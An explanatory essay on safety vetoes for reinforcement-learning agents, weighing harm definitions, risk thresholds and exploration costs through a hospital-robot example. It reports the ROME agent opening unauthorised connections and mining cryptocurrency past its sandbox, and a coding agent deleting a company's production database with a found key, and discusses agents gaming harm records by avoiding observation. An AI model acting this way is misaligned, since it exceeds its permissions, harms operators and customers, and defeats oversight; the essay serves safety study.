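# Vetoes that keep learning agents from catastrophe, and what they cost in exploration and learning

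## What a veto is and why learning makes it difficult

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a score for the result, and gradually starts to prefer actions that score well. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots, and language models that operate computers. It works best where a bad attempt does little harm, as in a game that restarts after every loss. In other settings, some attempts do irreversible harm, and a designer may want to rule them out before the agent tries them.

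A veto is a rule that removes an action from the agent's options because of the harm the action may do, whatever reward the agent expects from it. The harm that matters here is catastrophe, meaning harm to the agent or to someone else that nobody can repair. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" in the same sense. A catastrophe need not be on the scale of a war; the paper's examples include serious medical errors and the crash of a robotic vehicle.

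### Learning by trial and error

A commuter choosing a route to work faces a small version of the agent's problem. The *state* is the commuter's situation when choosing, including the station, the time and which lines are running. The *action* is the route. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, say the minutes saved over the slowest route. The *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as the list of actions to take in each state.

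Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe the same cycle formally. At each decision time $t$, the agent observes the state $S_t$ and selects an action $A_t$. It then receives a reward $R_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action, given the current state and everything that has happened so far. The agent does not know in advance how the environment will respond, so it has to learn while it acts.

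*Exploration* means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. Commuters seem to do too little of it. A strike on 5 and 6 February 2014 closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel-card records to follow passengers who had made exactly the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. Those who travelled differently during the strike were about 5 percentage points more likely than the rest to be using a new route a week later, when every station was open again, even though that route had been available before the strike. Other ways of deciding whom the strike had disrupted gave figures between 1 and 3 points.

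*Regret* measures what learning costs. It is the gap between what the agent achieved while learning and what a reference policy would have achieved over the same period, and the usual reference is the best policy available. Over $T$ decisions, Gazi and colleagues define it as the difference between two totals:

$$\text{regret}(T) = G_{\text{best}}(T) - G_{\text{learner}}(T)$$

Here $G_{\text{best}}(T)$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect on average, and $G_{\text{learner}}(T)$ is the total that the learning algorithm collects on average. For the commuter, regret is the total minutes lost by not taking the best route every day, including those lost to experiments that went badly. Exploring adds to regret today and may reduce it later. Outside theory, nobody can measure regret directly, because that would require already knowing the best policy.

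One of the simplest ways to explore is to take the action that looks best most of the time and, with some small probability, pick one at random. A commuter who did this would occasionally waste a morning. But because the random choice ignores consequences, the commuter would also eventually walk along the train track if that were one of the options.

### Proposal, gate and commitment

A veto stops an action after the agent has chosen it but before it takes effect. The chosen action is called the proposal, and the moment it takes effect in the world is called commitment. The gate is the mechanism that applies the veto between the two. It either lets the proposal through or replaces it with a fallback action, such as waiting or handing over to a person.

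Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) described an early, clear version of a veto in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They placed a program between the agent and its environment so that a human supervisor, or a set of rules the supervisor has written, can check every action the agent proposes. In their example, the agent moves on a grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. The program allows steps onto safe squares. If the agent proposes a step into lava, the program sends nothing to the environment and the agent stays where it was. The supervisor doesn't need to know how the agent learns, so the same program can be used with very different agents.

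A gate can also enforce rules that are not vetoes. Abel and colleagues analysed a rule that removes actions whose estimated long-run value, including reward, is too far below the best. If every estimate is within $\beta$ of the true value and the cut-off is $2\beta$ below the best estimate, the rule never removes the best action and never allows one that is more than $4\beta$ worse. This limits the loss in performance, but the rule still allows a dangerous action that a veto would block if the action's expected reward is high enough.

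### Why a penalty is not a veto

Suppose the commuter counts a crowded carriage as ten lost minutes. This is a penalty, because the commuter will still take a crowded train that saves more than ten minutes. The same commuter has a veto on walking to work through the tunnel, and refuses to do it no matter how many minutes it would save.

In reinforcement learning a penalty is a deduction from the reward. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on safety filters for learning systems, gives the standard form:

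$$r_\beta(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\,[h(s)]_+$$

$r(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The term $h(s)$ measures how far the state breaches a safety limit, and the bracket with the plus sign sets it to zero when there is no breach. The weight $\beta$ (unrelated to the estimation error above) is the penalty for each unit of breach. Some methods adjust $\beta$ automatically during training, and others alternate between improving reward and reducing breaches. All of them trade safety against performance within a single optimisation process, and for any fixed $\beta$ a large enough reward outweighs the penalty.

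Raising the penalty until no reward can outweigh it creates other problems. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty typically reproduces a strict limit exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Certain penalties with a sharp corner do so at a finite weight, under extra conditions. Very large weights also make training noisier and can leave the agent too cautious even where there is no danger.

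Penalties can still be the right choice. *Position* (2025), which argues for strict constraints in deep learning, concedes that a penalty is often more natural when the aim is to discourage something or trade it off against performance. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) makes a similar distinction, with hard limits for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a road collision, and soft limits for preferences, simulated training, and violations the system can recover from, such as briefly exceeding a speed. The review also notes that hard limits need an accurate model and cause some excess caution. It advises using penalties during training and a strict filter once the system is running. That works when training happens somewhere harmless, but an agent that learns on the job has no separate training period, so even its first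 attempts have real consequences.

### The difficulty with learning

An agent that learns by trial and error discovers that an action is catastrophic only by taking it. Where an agent can learn only by acting, Plaut and colleagues write, "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". This hardly matters for the commuter, who loses a quarter of an hour on a bad route and can start again the next morning. Most learning theory also assumes that mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues point out that the standard guarantees of low regret suppose either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent returns to a starting point after each episode. The usual test of success is that average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Any single loss of fixed size has a negligible effect on that average over enough steps, so an agent could kill someone on its third day and still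 pass.

An algorithm with a sound long-run guarantee may still perform very badly at first, when it has little data, and Gazi and colleagues stress that in health care those early decisions affect real people. They discuss phone apps that learn when to prompt patients to exercise. A patient who finds the prompts badly timed may delete the app, which also ends the learning.

A veto deals with this problem but also keeps the agent from learning what the blocked action would have done. Suppose the supervisor of the lava grid had mistaken a harmless red tile for lava. The gate would block every step the agent proposed onto that tile, so the agent could never learn from experience that the tile was different from real lava.

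Experience alone can show that a veto is too lax, but never that it is too strict. A missed catastrophe, where the gate allows an action that does catastrophic harm, is usually discovered, but only after the harm is done. A false veto, where the gate blocks an action that would have been safe, can go undetected for as long as the veto lasts, because the agent never sees what the blocked action would have done.

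Vetoes don't always reduce learning, though. When the London strike closed passengers' usual routes, they learned more because they had to try unfamiliar ones. Abel and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing actions helped agents learn faster because they had less to search through. But a veto always prevents the agent from getting direct evidence about the action it blocks.

Simulation can sometimes substitute for that evidence. Gazi and colleagues describe an agent that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation, where a crash does no damage. It then raced without learning any further, which was enough because the game hardly changes between races. Plaut and colleagues doubt that training beforehand can always be enough, because a sufficiently general agent will meet situations its training did not contain. They rely instead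 on a mentor, a person or system the agent can ask what to do in the present situation, and they prove results about how often it must ask.

### The ROME training run

An incident at the Chinese company Alibaba shows that exploration can produce results nobody foresaw. *Let It Flow* (December 2025), a technical report by a team there, describes ROME, a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by writing and running code. ROME was trained partly with reinforcement learning and worked in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to keep mistakes from spreading.

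Early one morning, the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first assumed that a wrong setting or an intruder was responsible, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. When the engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had opened an unauthorised connection from a company server to an outside address, and hardware set aside for training had been used for mining, though no task had requested or needed either.

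The cause is much less certain than the events. The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, meaning a by-product of pursuing something else, but reports no experiment that would test this. The team also does not make clear which version of the model was running. When the story reached the press in March 2026, The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) took the phrase to mean that the agent had apparently decided that extra computing power and money would help with its tasks. The published evidence does not show this. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* more cautiously called the origin of the mining unclear and suggested that the training data might have contained something similar.

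By the definition above, this was not a catastrophe. The team lists wasted computing, higher costs, and legal and reputational exposure, all of which a company can survive. The connection was already in use when the engineers traced its source, so the firewall raised an alarm after that action instead of blocking it. The team's sandbox platform does limit network access, but the account does not explain how the traffic got past those limits. The alarm did not come from the training curves, which engineers use to follow an agent's progress. A penalty for mining would have helped only if someone had thought to write one.

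Afterwards the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training, as Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). They built training tasks with hidden hazards and paired them with examples of safe conduct. One rule they wanted the agent to learn was not to carry out irreversible operations without explicit authorisation. Such training should make bad proposals rarer, but it doesn't stop the ones that remain.

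### A delivery robot in a hospital

The trade-offs are easier to see in a much simpler agent, such as a robot that carries medicines and linen around a hospital. In one deployment it makes 10,000 choices, each between taking a short cut and waiting.

| What happens | Value in units |
|---|---|
| The robot takes the short cut without an accident | 1 |
| The robot waits | 0 |
| The robot collides with a patient | −100,000 |
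| The robot falls down the stairs and is a total loss | −5,000 |

The state is what the robot's sensors detect, such as people in the corridor, a wet floor, or an open door to the stairwell. The proposal is the short cut, and the fallback action is waiting. The gate sits between the robot's decision and its motors. A gate that vetoed every short cut would prevent both kinds of accident there, but it would leave the robot with a total of zero.

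The two accidents differ in more than the amount of harm. A fall destroys the robot, so it cannot learn from the fall, though its records could still help another robot. After a collision, the robot may well go on working and learning, but the patient has been harmed. The units put both harms on one scale so that a hospital can compare different designs. Under a veto, a busy morning's deliveries cannot offset either harm.

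When deployment begins, neither the robot nor the hospital knows how likely either accident is in any given corridor. Some shortcuts that look dangerous are safe.

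## Choosing the harms the veto covers

The hospital's table lists only two accidents. Nobody thought to include a robot parking across a fire exit or carrying an infection from one ward to the next, so the gate will allow both. Researchers have specified catastrophe in four main ways, and each leaves a different kind of gap.

### Four ways to specify a catastrophe

One way to choose the harms is to let a human overseer decide. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call an action catastrophic if the overseer considers it "unacceptable under any circumstances", even at the start of training. An overseer may tolerate a learning car that drives too slowly, but won't let it hit a pedestrian even once. Nobody has to write the definition down, which helps where accidents are too varied to list. But because the definition exists only in the overseer's head, two nurses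 supervising the hospital robot might disagree about which actions are catastrophic. Overseers also can't object to a danger they fail to notice.

A list is easier to inspect. Abel and colleagues store pairs of a state and an action, such as standing beside lava and stepping into it, and show that a gate with such a list never lets a listed pair through, though the guarantee covers only those pairs. A list suits a small grid, but a hospital corridor needs a rule instead, because every arrangement of people is a different state and there are infinitely many of them. Abel and colleagues used a rule in a simplified version of the video game Pong, where they set a speed limit for the paddle and blocked any action that would break it. A single speed limit covers infinitely many states, but in a corridor it would also block fast movement that endangers nobody.

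Plaut and colleagues, whose test is whether anyone can repair the harm, build that test into the way they score the agent. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened so far. The agent's score over $T$ steps is the product

$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T$$

which is its chance of getting through the whole period. A single factor of zero makes the total zero, so good days cannot make up for a terrible one.

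Plaut and colleagues describe work by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) that infers irreversibility from the order of events, without any notion of harm. If one state always comes before another, the agent probably cannot get back to the earlier one. But a ban on all irreversible steps would stop the robot from giving a patient the right medicine, since the patient cannot return it once it is swallowed. The definition therefore has to mention harm as well.

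Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a variable $H$ that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not, and they allow for uncertainty about what "harm" means. In a simplified form, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to harm is

$$P(H=1 \mid s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,P_{\text{harm}}(H=1 \mid s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, and $P_{\text{harm}}$ is the chance that $s'$ counts as harm, which can depend on what people meant. Suppose the hospital's instruction is "do not injure patients", and a shortcut carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a light bump and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious collision. If "injure" means only serious collisions, the risk is 0.00001. If there is a 20% chance that the hospital also meant bumps, the risk rises to 0.00021, or 21 times as much,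 so the gate is more cautious while the meaning is unsettled.

A yes-or-no variable ignores severity, so if it covers bumps, a bump counts as much as a death. Someone also has to choose which events count as harmful. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar variable in a guardrail, treats this choice as a normative decision for people to make and does not try to settle whether designers have chosen well. According to the paper, a definition that could withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

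### The PocketOS deletion

Whether harm can be repaired often depends less on the action than on its surroundings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the testing environment of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent ran into a mismatch in access credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access key it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but the key could also be used to delete data held by the hosting provider, Railway. In nine seconds, one command erased the live database and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old.

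The next morning, people came to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The loss turned out to be repairable because Railway kept separate disaster backups off site. Its chief executive had the data restored within half an hour of getting in touch with Crane, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

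Another Railway customer had erased the wrong volume with the same command eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer, posting as antjanlaban, asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee answered that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to volumes deleted through the website's dashboard. Railway has since added a delay to the command too.

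The scope of a veto on "irreversible actions" depends on backups, undo periods and access rights, all of which a company can change without changing the agent. Until someone has checked them, it is safer to treat a deletion as permanent. It may be better still to make deletions reversible. With a 48-hour delay and a copy stored elsewhere, deleting a database is only a nuisance, and the veto can be reserved for other actions.

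A definition based on irreparable harm also needs to set a minimum size of harm. Restoring the data did not recover the Saturday morning that the rental businesses had lost, but few designers would use a veto to prevent a permanent loss that small.

The agent's instructions did include a rule against destructive actions. As the agent reproduced it afterwards, the rule began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the agent's deletion of a storage volume.

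### Harm to the agent and harm to others

The rental businesses had no say in how PocketOS used its coding agent, and nothing the agent could have learned from the deletion would have made up for the harm they suffered that Saturday. An agent that destroys itself bears part of the loss, because it forfeits its later deliveries. A fall at the first of the 10,000 choices loses the 5,000 units in the hospital's table plus up to 9,999 units from later deliveries, for a total of up to 14,999. That total shrinks over the deployment to 5,000 at the last choice, when no later deliveries remain.

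An agent that maximises long-run reward has some reason to stay intact. In a test that Bengio and colleagues ran for their 2024 paper, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and any reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. Under a loose guardrail, taking more risk increased the agent's reward up to a point, after which it lost more reward to early explosions than it gained from the added risk.

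Whether losing an agent counts as a catastrophe also depends on how easily it can be replaced. Researchers who train agents on Atari games don't care if the agents die millions of times, as Saunders and colleagues point out. For one game, they simply declared that dying on the first level was a catastrophe. If the hospital can load the robot's records into a replacement, a fall mostly costs the hospital money.

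The patient has no such protection. A collision harms the patient as much at the robot's first choice as at its last, and whatever the robot learns from it helps other patients. Unless the designer includes this harm in the reward or the veto, the robot has no reason to avoid it.

Avoiding one harm can mean risking the other. Suppose the robot is sliding on a wet floor and must either go down the stairs or swerve towards a patient. On the hospital's scale, a collision is 20 times as bad as losing the robot, so swerving is better if the chance of hitting the patient is below 5%. Near the start of the deployment, when a fall would lose almost 15,000 units, swerving is better up to a chance of about 15%. The higher the robot's expected usefulness, the more danger to the patient this calculation allows.

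A strict ranking avoids that result. The gate first removes every action that is too dangerous to people and only then compares the risks to the robot. If every action is too dangerous, it picks the one that endangers people least, even if the robot falls down the stairs. The ranking needs some tolerance, or the robot would destroy itself to spare a patient a one-in-a-billion risk. A robot falling down a stairwell can also land on someone, in which case the fall also counts as harm to others.

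### Several people at risk

When an action endangers several people, adding up their risks can mislead, as *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) explains. If $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ suffers the harm, the sum $p_1 + \dots + p_n$ is the expected number of victims. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same sum as a policy that gives each of $n$ people a $1/n$ chance of harm, yet most people find it much worse to single out a victim. The sum is also the same whether 1,000 victims are a random sample of the population or all belong to one poor minority.

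The main alternative is to look at the person facing the greatest risk. The two methods can disagree about which way the robot should go:

| Route | People exposed | Risk to each | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past a single bed | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Through a large ward | 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.002 |

Minimising total risk favours the route past the single bed, while minimising the risk to the worst-off person favours the ward route. A limit on total risk alone allows one patient to bear nearly all of it, and a limit on individual risk alone allows tiny risks to many people to add up until someone is likely to be harmed. Since a gate only has to rule actions out, the hospital can impose both limits, though this blocks more routes.

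Beckers and colleagues also discuss a proposal to adjust each probability, before adding, to match how people react to risk. This is a poor guide for vetoes, where most of the probabilities are small, because people sometimes ignore small probabilities and sometimes exaggerate them.

### When waiting does the damage

A veto normally relies on a safe fallback action, such as having a hospital robot wait in a corridor. Waiting is harmless when the robot is carrying sheets, but it could kill a patient in shock who needs the adrenaline the robot is carrying.

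Whether waiting then counts as harm depends on the comparison. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), an action harms someone if it leaves them below a default level of welfare and if an alternative would have left them better off. *Quantifying Harm* turns this into an amount. Once the action has caused the outcome, the harm relative to a given alternative is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(d,u') - u\bigr)$$

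where $u$ is the person's actual welfare, $u'$ is their welfare under the alternative, and $d$ is the default. Count survival as 1 and death as 0, and suppose that the robot waits and the patient dies, although a prompt delivery would have saved them. If the default is the care a patient can normally expect, $d$ is 1 and so is the harm. If the default is a hospital with no way to deliver the drug, $d$ is 0 and waiting did no harm at all.

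The baseline can also change how two treatments compare. Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, and a second cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive with either drug. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares each drug with no treatment in this case. By that measure, the first drug harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, those who would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues also compare the drugs with each other, and find that the first harms 16% and the second 20%. Under their definition, a doctor can harm a patient by withholding a drug that would have worked.

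Bengio, Richardson and colleagues count only the danger an output adds compared with withholding it, so withholding always scores zero, however dangerous it is. They acknowledge this and call for a separate analysis wherever abstaining carries risk. Suppose the patient in shock has a 30% chance of dying if the robot waits and a 1% chance if it takes the short cut. A gate with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 blocks the short cut and leaves the patient with the 30% risk. A gate that compares the short cut with waiting allows it, but would also allow a short cut with a 29% risk. Allowing that much risk makes sense only if the robot cannot call a nurse instead.

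The designer has to judge the fallback action by the same definition of harm as the proposed action, and may need several fallbacks. Counting every omission as a harm would go too far, because the robot could always be helping someone somewhere in the building. A workable limit is to count omissions only in tasks the robot has already taken on.

### Harms fixed many steps earlier

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if it can still be avoided at the last moment. They used only this kind in their experiments, so the overseer needed to recognise imminent danger but did not have to be good at the game. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. Abel and colleagues make the same distinction with cars. A slow car can brake just before an obstacle, but the driver of a fast one has to see the danger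 sooner.

For the hospital robot, the difference depends on braking distance. A robot moving at 1 metre per second that can slow by 1 metre per second every second stops within half a metre. If a wet floor cuts its braking to a fifth of that, it needs two and a half metres, and a veto on rolling over the top step would come too late. The definition has to include every state from which no available action can prevent the fall, such as moving at that speed two metres from the stairs on a wet floor.

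Other harms take effect hours after the mistake. If the robot collects the wrong drug in the morning and a nurse gives it to a patient at night, someone watching the corridor will see nothing wrong, so the veto has to cover the collection.

### Signs of a bad definition

Hospitals learn about many injuries from incident forms, so a designer may end up defining harm as whatever the forms record. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare two theories that a learning system might hold. In one, $H=1$ means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, and more data will not separate them. If the recording ever fails, the theory about records fits the data better, because the system learns from records. A robot guided by that theory could meet its safety target by using corridors where nobody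 would notice an accident. If switching off the cameras would lower measured harm, the definition has this problem. One remedy is to count interference with the records as a harm too.

Wording can mislead safety filters just as much. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), filters flagged nearly all robot instructions that bluntly stated a harmful purpose, but most filters missed almost every instruction that only implied one.

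A definition can also be so wide that it blocks ordinary mistakes. *PL-Guard* (2026), a paper on filters for language models, counts both refusing harmless requests and helping with harmful ones as failures. For a learning agent, a useful check is whether an overseer would have tolerated the blocked action on the first day of training. The veto should allow late deliveries and wrong turns, because a robot that is never allowed to take a wrong turn will have trouble learning its way around the building.

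Under some definitions of harm, a veto that blocks every harmful action must also block some acceptable ones. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a version of this for language models that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks a policy, a filter that blocks every violation must also block infinitely many acceptable outputs. The proof doesn't show how often this matters in practice, and designers can choose definitions that a machine can check. "No contact with a patient" is cruder than "no injury to a patient", but a sensor in the robot's bumper can detect contact.

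## Setting the threshold

No corridor in the hospital is perfectly safe, so a gate that blocked every short cut with some chance of a collision would block them all. The hospital therefore has to set a threshold, the estimated probability of catastrophe above which the gate vetoes an action.

### The break-even point

One way to find a first number is to compare what an action gains with what it could lose. Let $b$ be the benefit if nothing goes wrong, $L$ the loss if the harm occurs, and $p$ the probability of harm. If waiting is worth zero, the action beats waiting on average when

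$$(1-p)\,b - p\,L > 0$$

which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{b}{b+L}$$

A shortcut gains the robot 1 unit, and a collision with a patient loses it 100,000. The break-even threshold is therefore 1/100,001, or about 1 in 100,000. If waiting does $w$ units of damage on average, the numerator becomes $b+w$. If delaying an urgent dose does 1,000 units of damage, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100.

For a fall down the stairs, $L$ is 5,000 if the hospital counts only the price of the robot, and the threshold is 1 in 5,001. Adding $V$, the value of the later deliveries that a fall would forfeit, lowers that threshold:

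$$p < \frac{b}{b+5{,}000+V}$$

| Choice | Choices still to come | Loss from a fall | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9,999 | 14,999 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 5,000th | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
| 10,000th | 0 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,001 |

The table values each later choice at 1 unit, the most it can be worth. Counting those choices lowers the first threshold for risk to the robot to a third of what the robot's price alone would give. That threshold rises as fewer choices remain, and at the last choice the robot may take three times as much risk with itself as at the first. The threshold for patients stays at 1 in 100,000 throughout.

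A short cut can pass both tests and still not be worth taking. At the last choice, a collision risk of 1 in 200,000 is half the patient threshold, and a fall risk of 1 in 8,000 is about five eighths of the robot's. Together, the two risks carry an expected loss of 1.125 units, more than the delivery is worth. A hospital that puts both harms on one scale should express each risk as a fraction of its own threshold and allow the short cut only if the fractions add up to less than 1.

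This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, and it becomes a veto only if the agent can't change $b$. A robot that entered its own estimate of the benefit could value a delivery at 1,000 units and get a threshold of about 1 in 100, which would reduce the veto to a penalty. To keep the veto, people have to fix $b$ in advance, perhaps with one value for routine deliveries and another for emergencies, and a nurse has to decide which deliveries are emergencies.

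### From one choice to ten thousand

A risk of 1 in 100,000 sounds small, but the robot makes 10,000 choices. If every one of them is a short cut right at the threshold, the chance of at least one collision is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. This is 1 minus the product score of Plaut and colleagues, which, as they point out, doesn't require the risks to be independent.

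At the break-even threshold, the deployment as a whole is also worth nothing, because the robot gains about 10,000 units from its short cuts and loses, on average, 10,000 units to collisions. At the robot's own threshold, if every short cut carried exactly the fall risk that the table allows, the robot would have a one in three chance of surviving all 10,000 choices.

A risk budget starts from the other end. The hospital decides on the total probability of catastrophe it will accept over the whole deployment and works back to the single choice. With a budget of $\delta$ and $T$ choices, an even split gives each choice

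$$p \le \frac{\delta}{T}$$

This never exceeds the budget, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. A budget of 1% over 10,000 choices allows a risk of about 1 in a million per choice, a tenth of the break-even threshold. The expected loss from collisions is then at most about 1,000 units, against a possible gain of 10,000. But the gate also blocks every short cut with a risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, although each would be worth taking by itself.

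Both numbers refer to the real risk, but the gate uses only an estimate of it. If the estimates are ten times too low, a risk budget of 1% allows a real risk of nearly 10%.

### Spending a risk budget

An even split is the easiest to check, but it gives the robot no extra room to explore at the start, when it has learned the least and has the most deliveries left in which to use what it learns. The hospital could instead allot half the budget to the first 1,000 choices and half to the other 9,000. The early threshold would be 1 in 200,000, five times looser than under an even split, and the later one would be 1 in 1.8 million. But the robot's risk estimates would probably be worst early on, when the gate is most permissive.

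The hospital could also reserve part of the risk budget for the most informative actions. Suppose it sets aside a tenth for 100 trial runs through unfamiliar corridors, each with a risk of up to 1 in 100,000. The remaining 9,900 choices share the rest, about 1 in 1.1 million each. Each trial run gets ten times the risk allowance it would have under an even split, and ordinary deliveries lose only about a tenth of theirs. This seems the best of the three plans if someone can identify the informative runs beforehand, because a few such runs need so little of the budget. A robot that chose for itself which runs counted as trials could use the reserve for ordinary deliveries.

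| Plan | Choices | Threshold per choice | Share of the 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | all 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | all |
| Early learning | first 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 | half |
| | other 9,000 | 1 in 1,800,000 | half |
| Trial runs | 100 trials | 1 in 100,000 | a tenth |
| | other 9,900 | 1 in 1,100,000 | nine tenths |

Most short cuts will carry less risk than the threshold allows. A gate can subtract the estimated risk of each action it allows from a total risk budget for the deployment, so that very safe deliveries leave more of the budget for later. But a robot that uses its budget too quickly may have none left by the autumn, and will then have to wait in the corridor until the deployment ends.

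Repeated decisions also raise the question of how to count past risks that caused no harm. Lazar (2016), in *Anton's Game*, lists sunk costs and tiny probabilities among the problems that an iterated decision poses for theories built on moral constraints. Suppose the hospital spreads a 1% collision budget evenly over a deployment. If there has been no collision by the halfway point, the chance of one in the remaining half is about 0.5%. If the hospital planned from the beginning to allow a full 1% for the second half after a safe first half, it accepted a total risk of about 1.5%. A 1% budget that renews every month comes to more than 11% over a year.

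### Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

Some people will object to trading deliveries against patients at all. In moral philosophy, absolutists hold that certain acts, such as punishing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. A veto likewise forbids certain acts whatever their benefits, and it faces the same problem when nobody can be sure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. Jackson and Smith (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that absolutists have no acceptable way of handling such cases.

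A ban on any risk of wrongdoing forbids nearly everything. As Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, almost any action might break a promise the person has forgotten making. A ban on only certain wrongdoing would almost never apply. That leaves a probability cut-off, which Jackson and Smith argue against with an example about two skiers.

Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only a marksman can stop them. The marksman believes that killing a deliberate attacker is required but that killing someone who causes the danger innocently is absolutely forbidden. Suppose the marksman must not shoot if the chance of killing an innocent person is above 5%, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Considered separately, each skier should be shot. But the chance that at least one of them is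 innocent is 7.8%, so the marksman must not shoot both. The robot's short cuts have the same structure, with 10,000 short cuts in place of two skiers.

One published reply is to count risk person by person. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, argue that the cut-off survives if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of wrongful death, and nobody faces the combined 7.8%. Huemer answers with the case of a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways. Shooting the enemy leader's brother carries a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person. Destroying one of ten cities, picked at random, is certain to kill a million innocent people, but each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. A limit of 10% per person would require the soldier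 to bomb the city. The limit also leaves the original puzzle in place when several small risks fall on the same person, such as a patient whose bed is beside a busy corridor.

Hawley (2008), in *Moral Absolutism Defended*, proposed a rule that closely resembles a gate. The agent first eliminates every option whose probability of wrongdoing is above the cut-off, then chooses among the rest in some other way. The marksman eliminates shooting both skiers at the first step, and shoots one. The rule needs another provision for cases where every option, including doing nothing, is above the cut-off.

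Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, addresses a different complaint, that any cut-off is arbitrary, such as one that allows a 27% chance of breaking a promise but forbids a 28% chance. Tarsney derives a cut-off from the very weak principle that one should never choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. In the example, someone may have promised to help a friend paint a house but would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise ranks above any pleasure, and breaking one ranks below any displeasure. If no promise exists, the game is worth 20 and painting 5. The cut-off is then exactly a 50% chance that the promise exists. At 50%, painting is just as likely as the game to be worth at least 20 and more likely to be worth at least 5, so the principle rules out the game. At 49%, the game is slightly more likely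 to be worth at least 20, so the principle no longer rules it out.

There is a reason for that number, but the hospital can't use it because it would let the robot take a 49% risk of hitting a patient. Tarsney concedes that it seems much too lax for grave wrongs and presents it as a minimum that other principles could tighten. When people are also uncertain about the other outcomes of their options, the same reasoning can lower the cut-off arbitrarily close to zero.

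Tarsney handles the skiers by judging each choice separately and never assessing the combined risk. This works less well if the marksman can only hit both skiers with a single bullet. That one choice carries a 7.8% risk and is forbidden, though two separate shots would have been allowed. Tarsney accepts this drawback. The hospital is in a similar position to the marksman with one bullet, because a single decision to deploy the robot exposes patients to the risk of all 10,000 short cuts. The hospital can still switch the robot off halfway, but it can't reasonably ignore the combined risk when it signs the contract.

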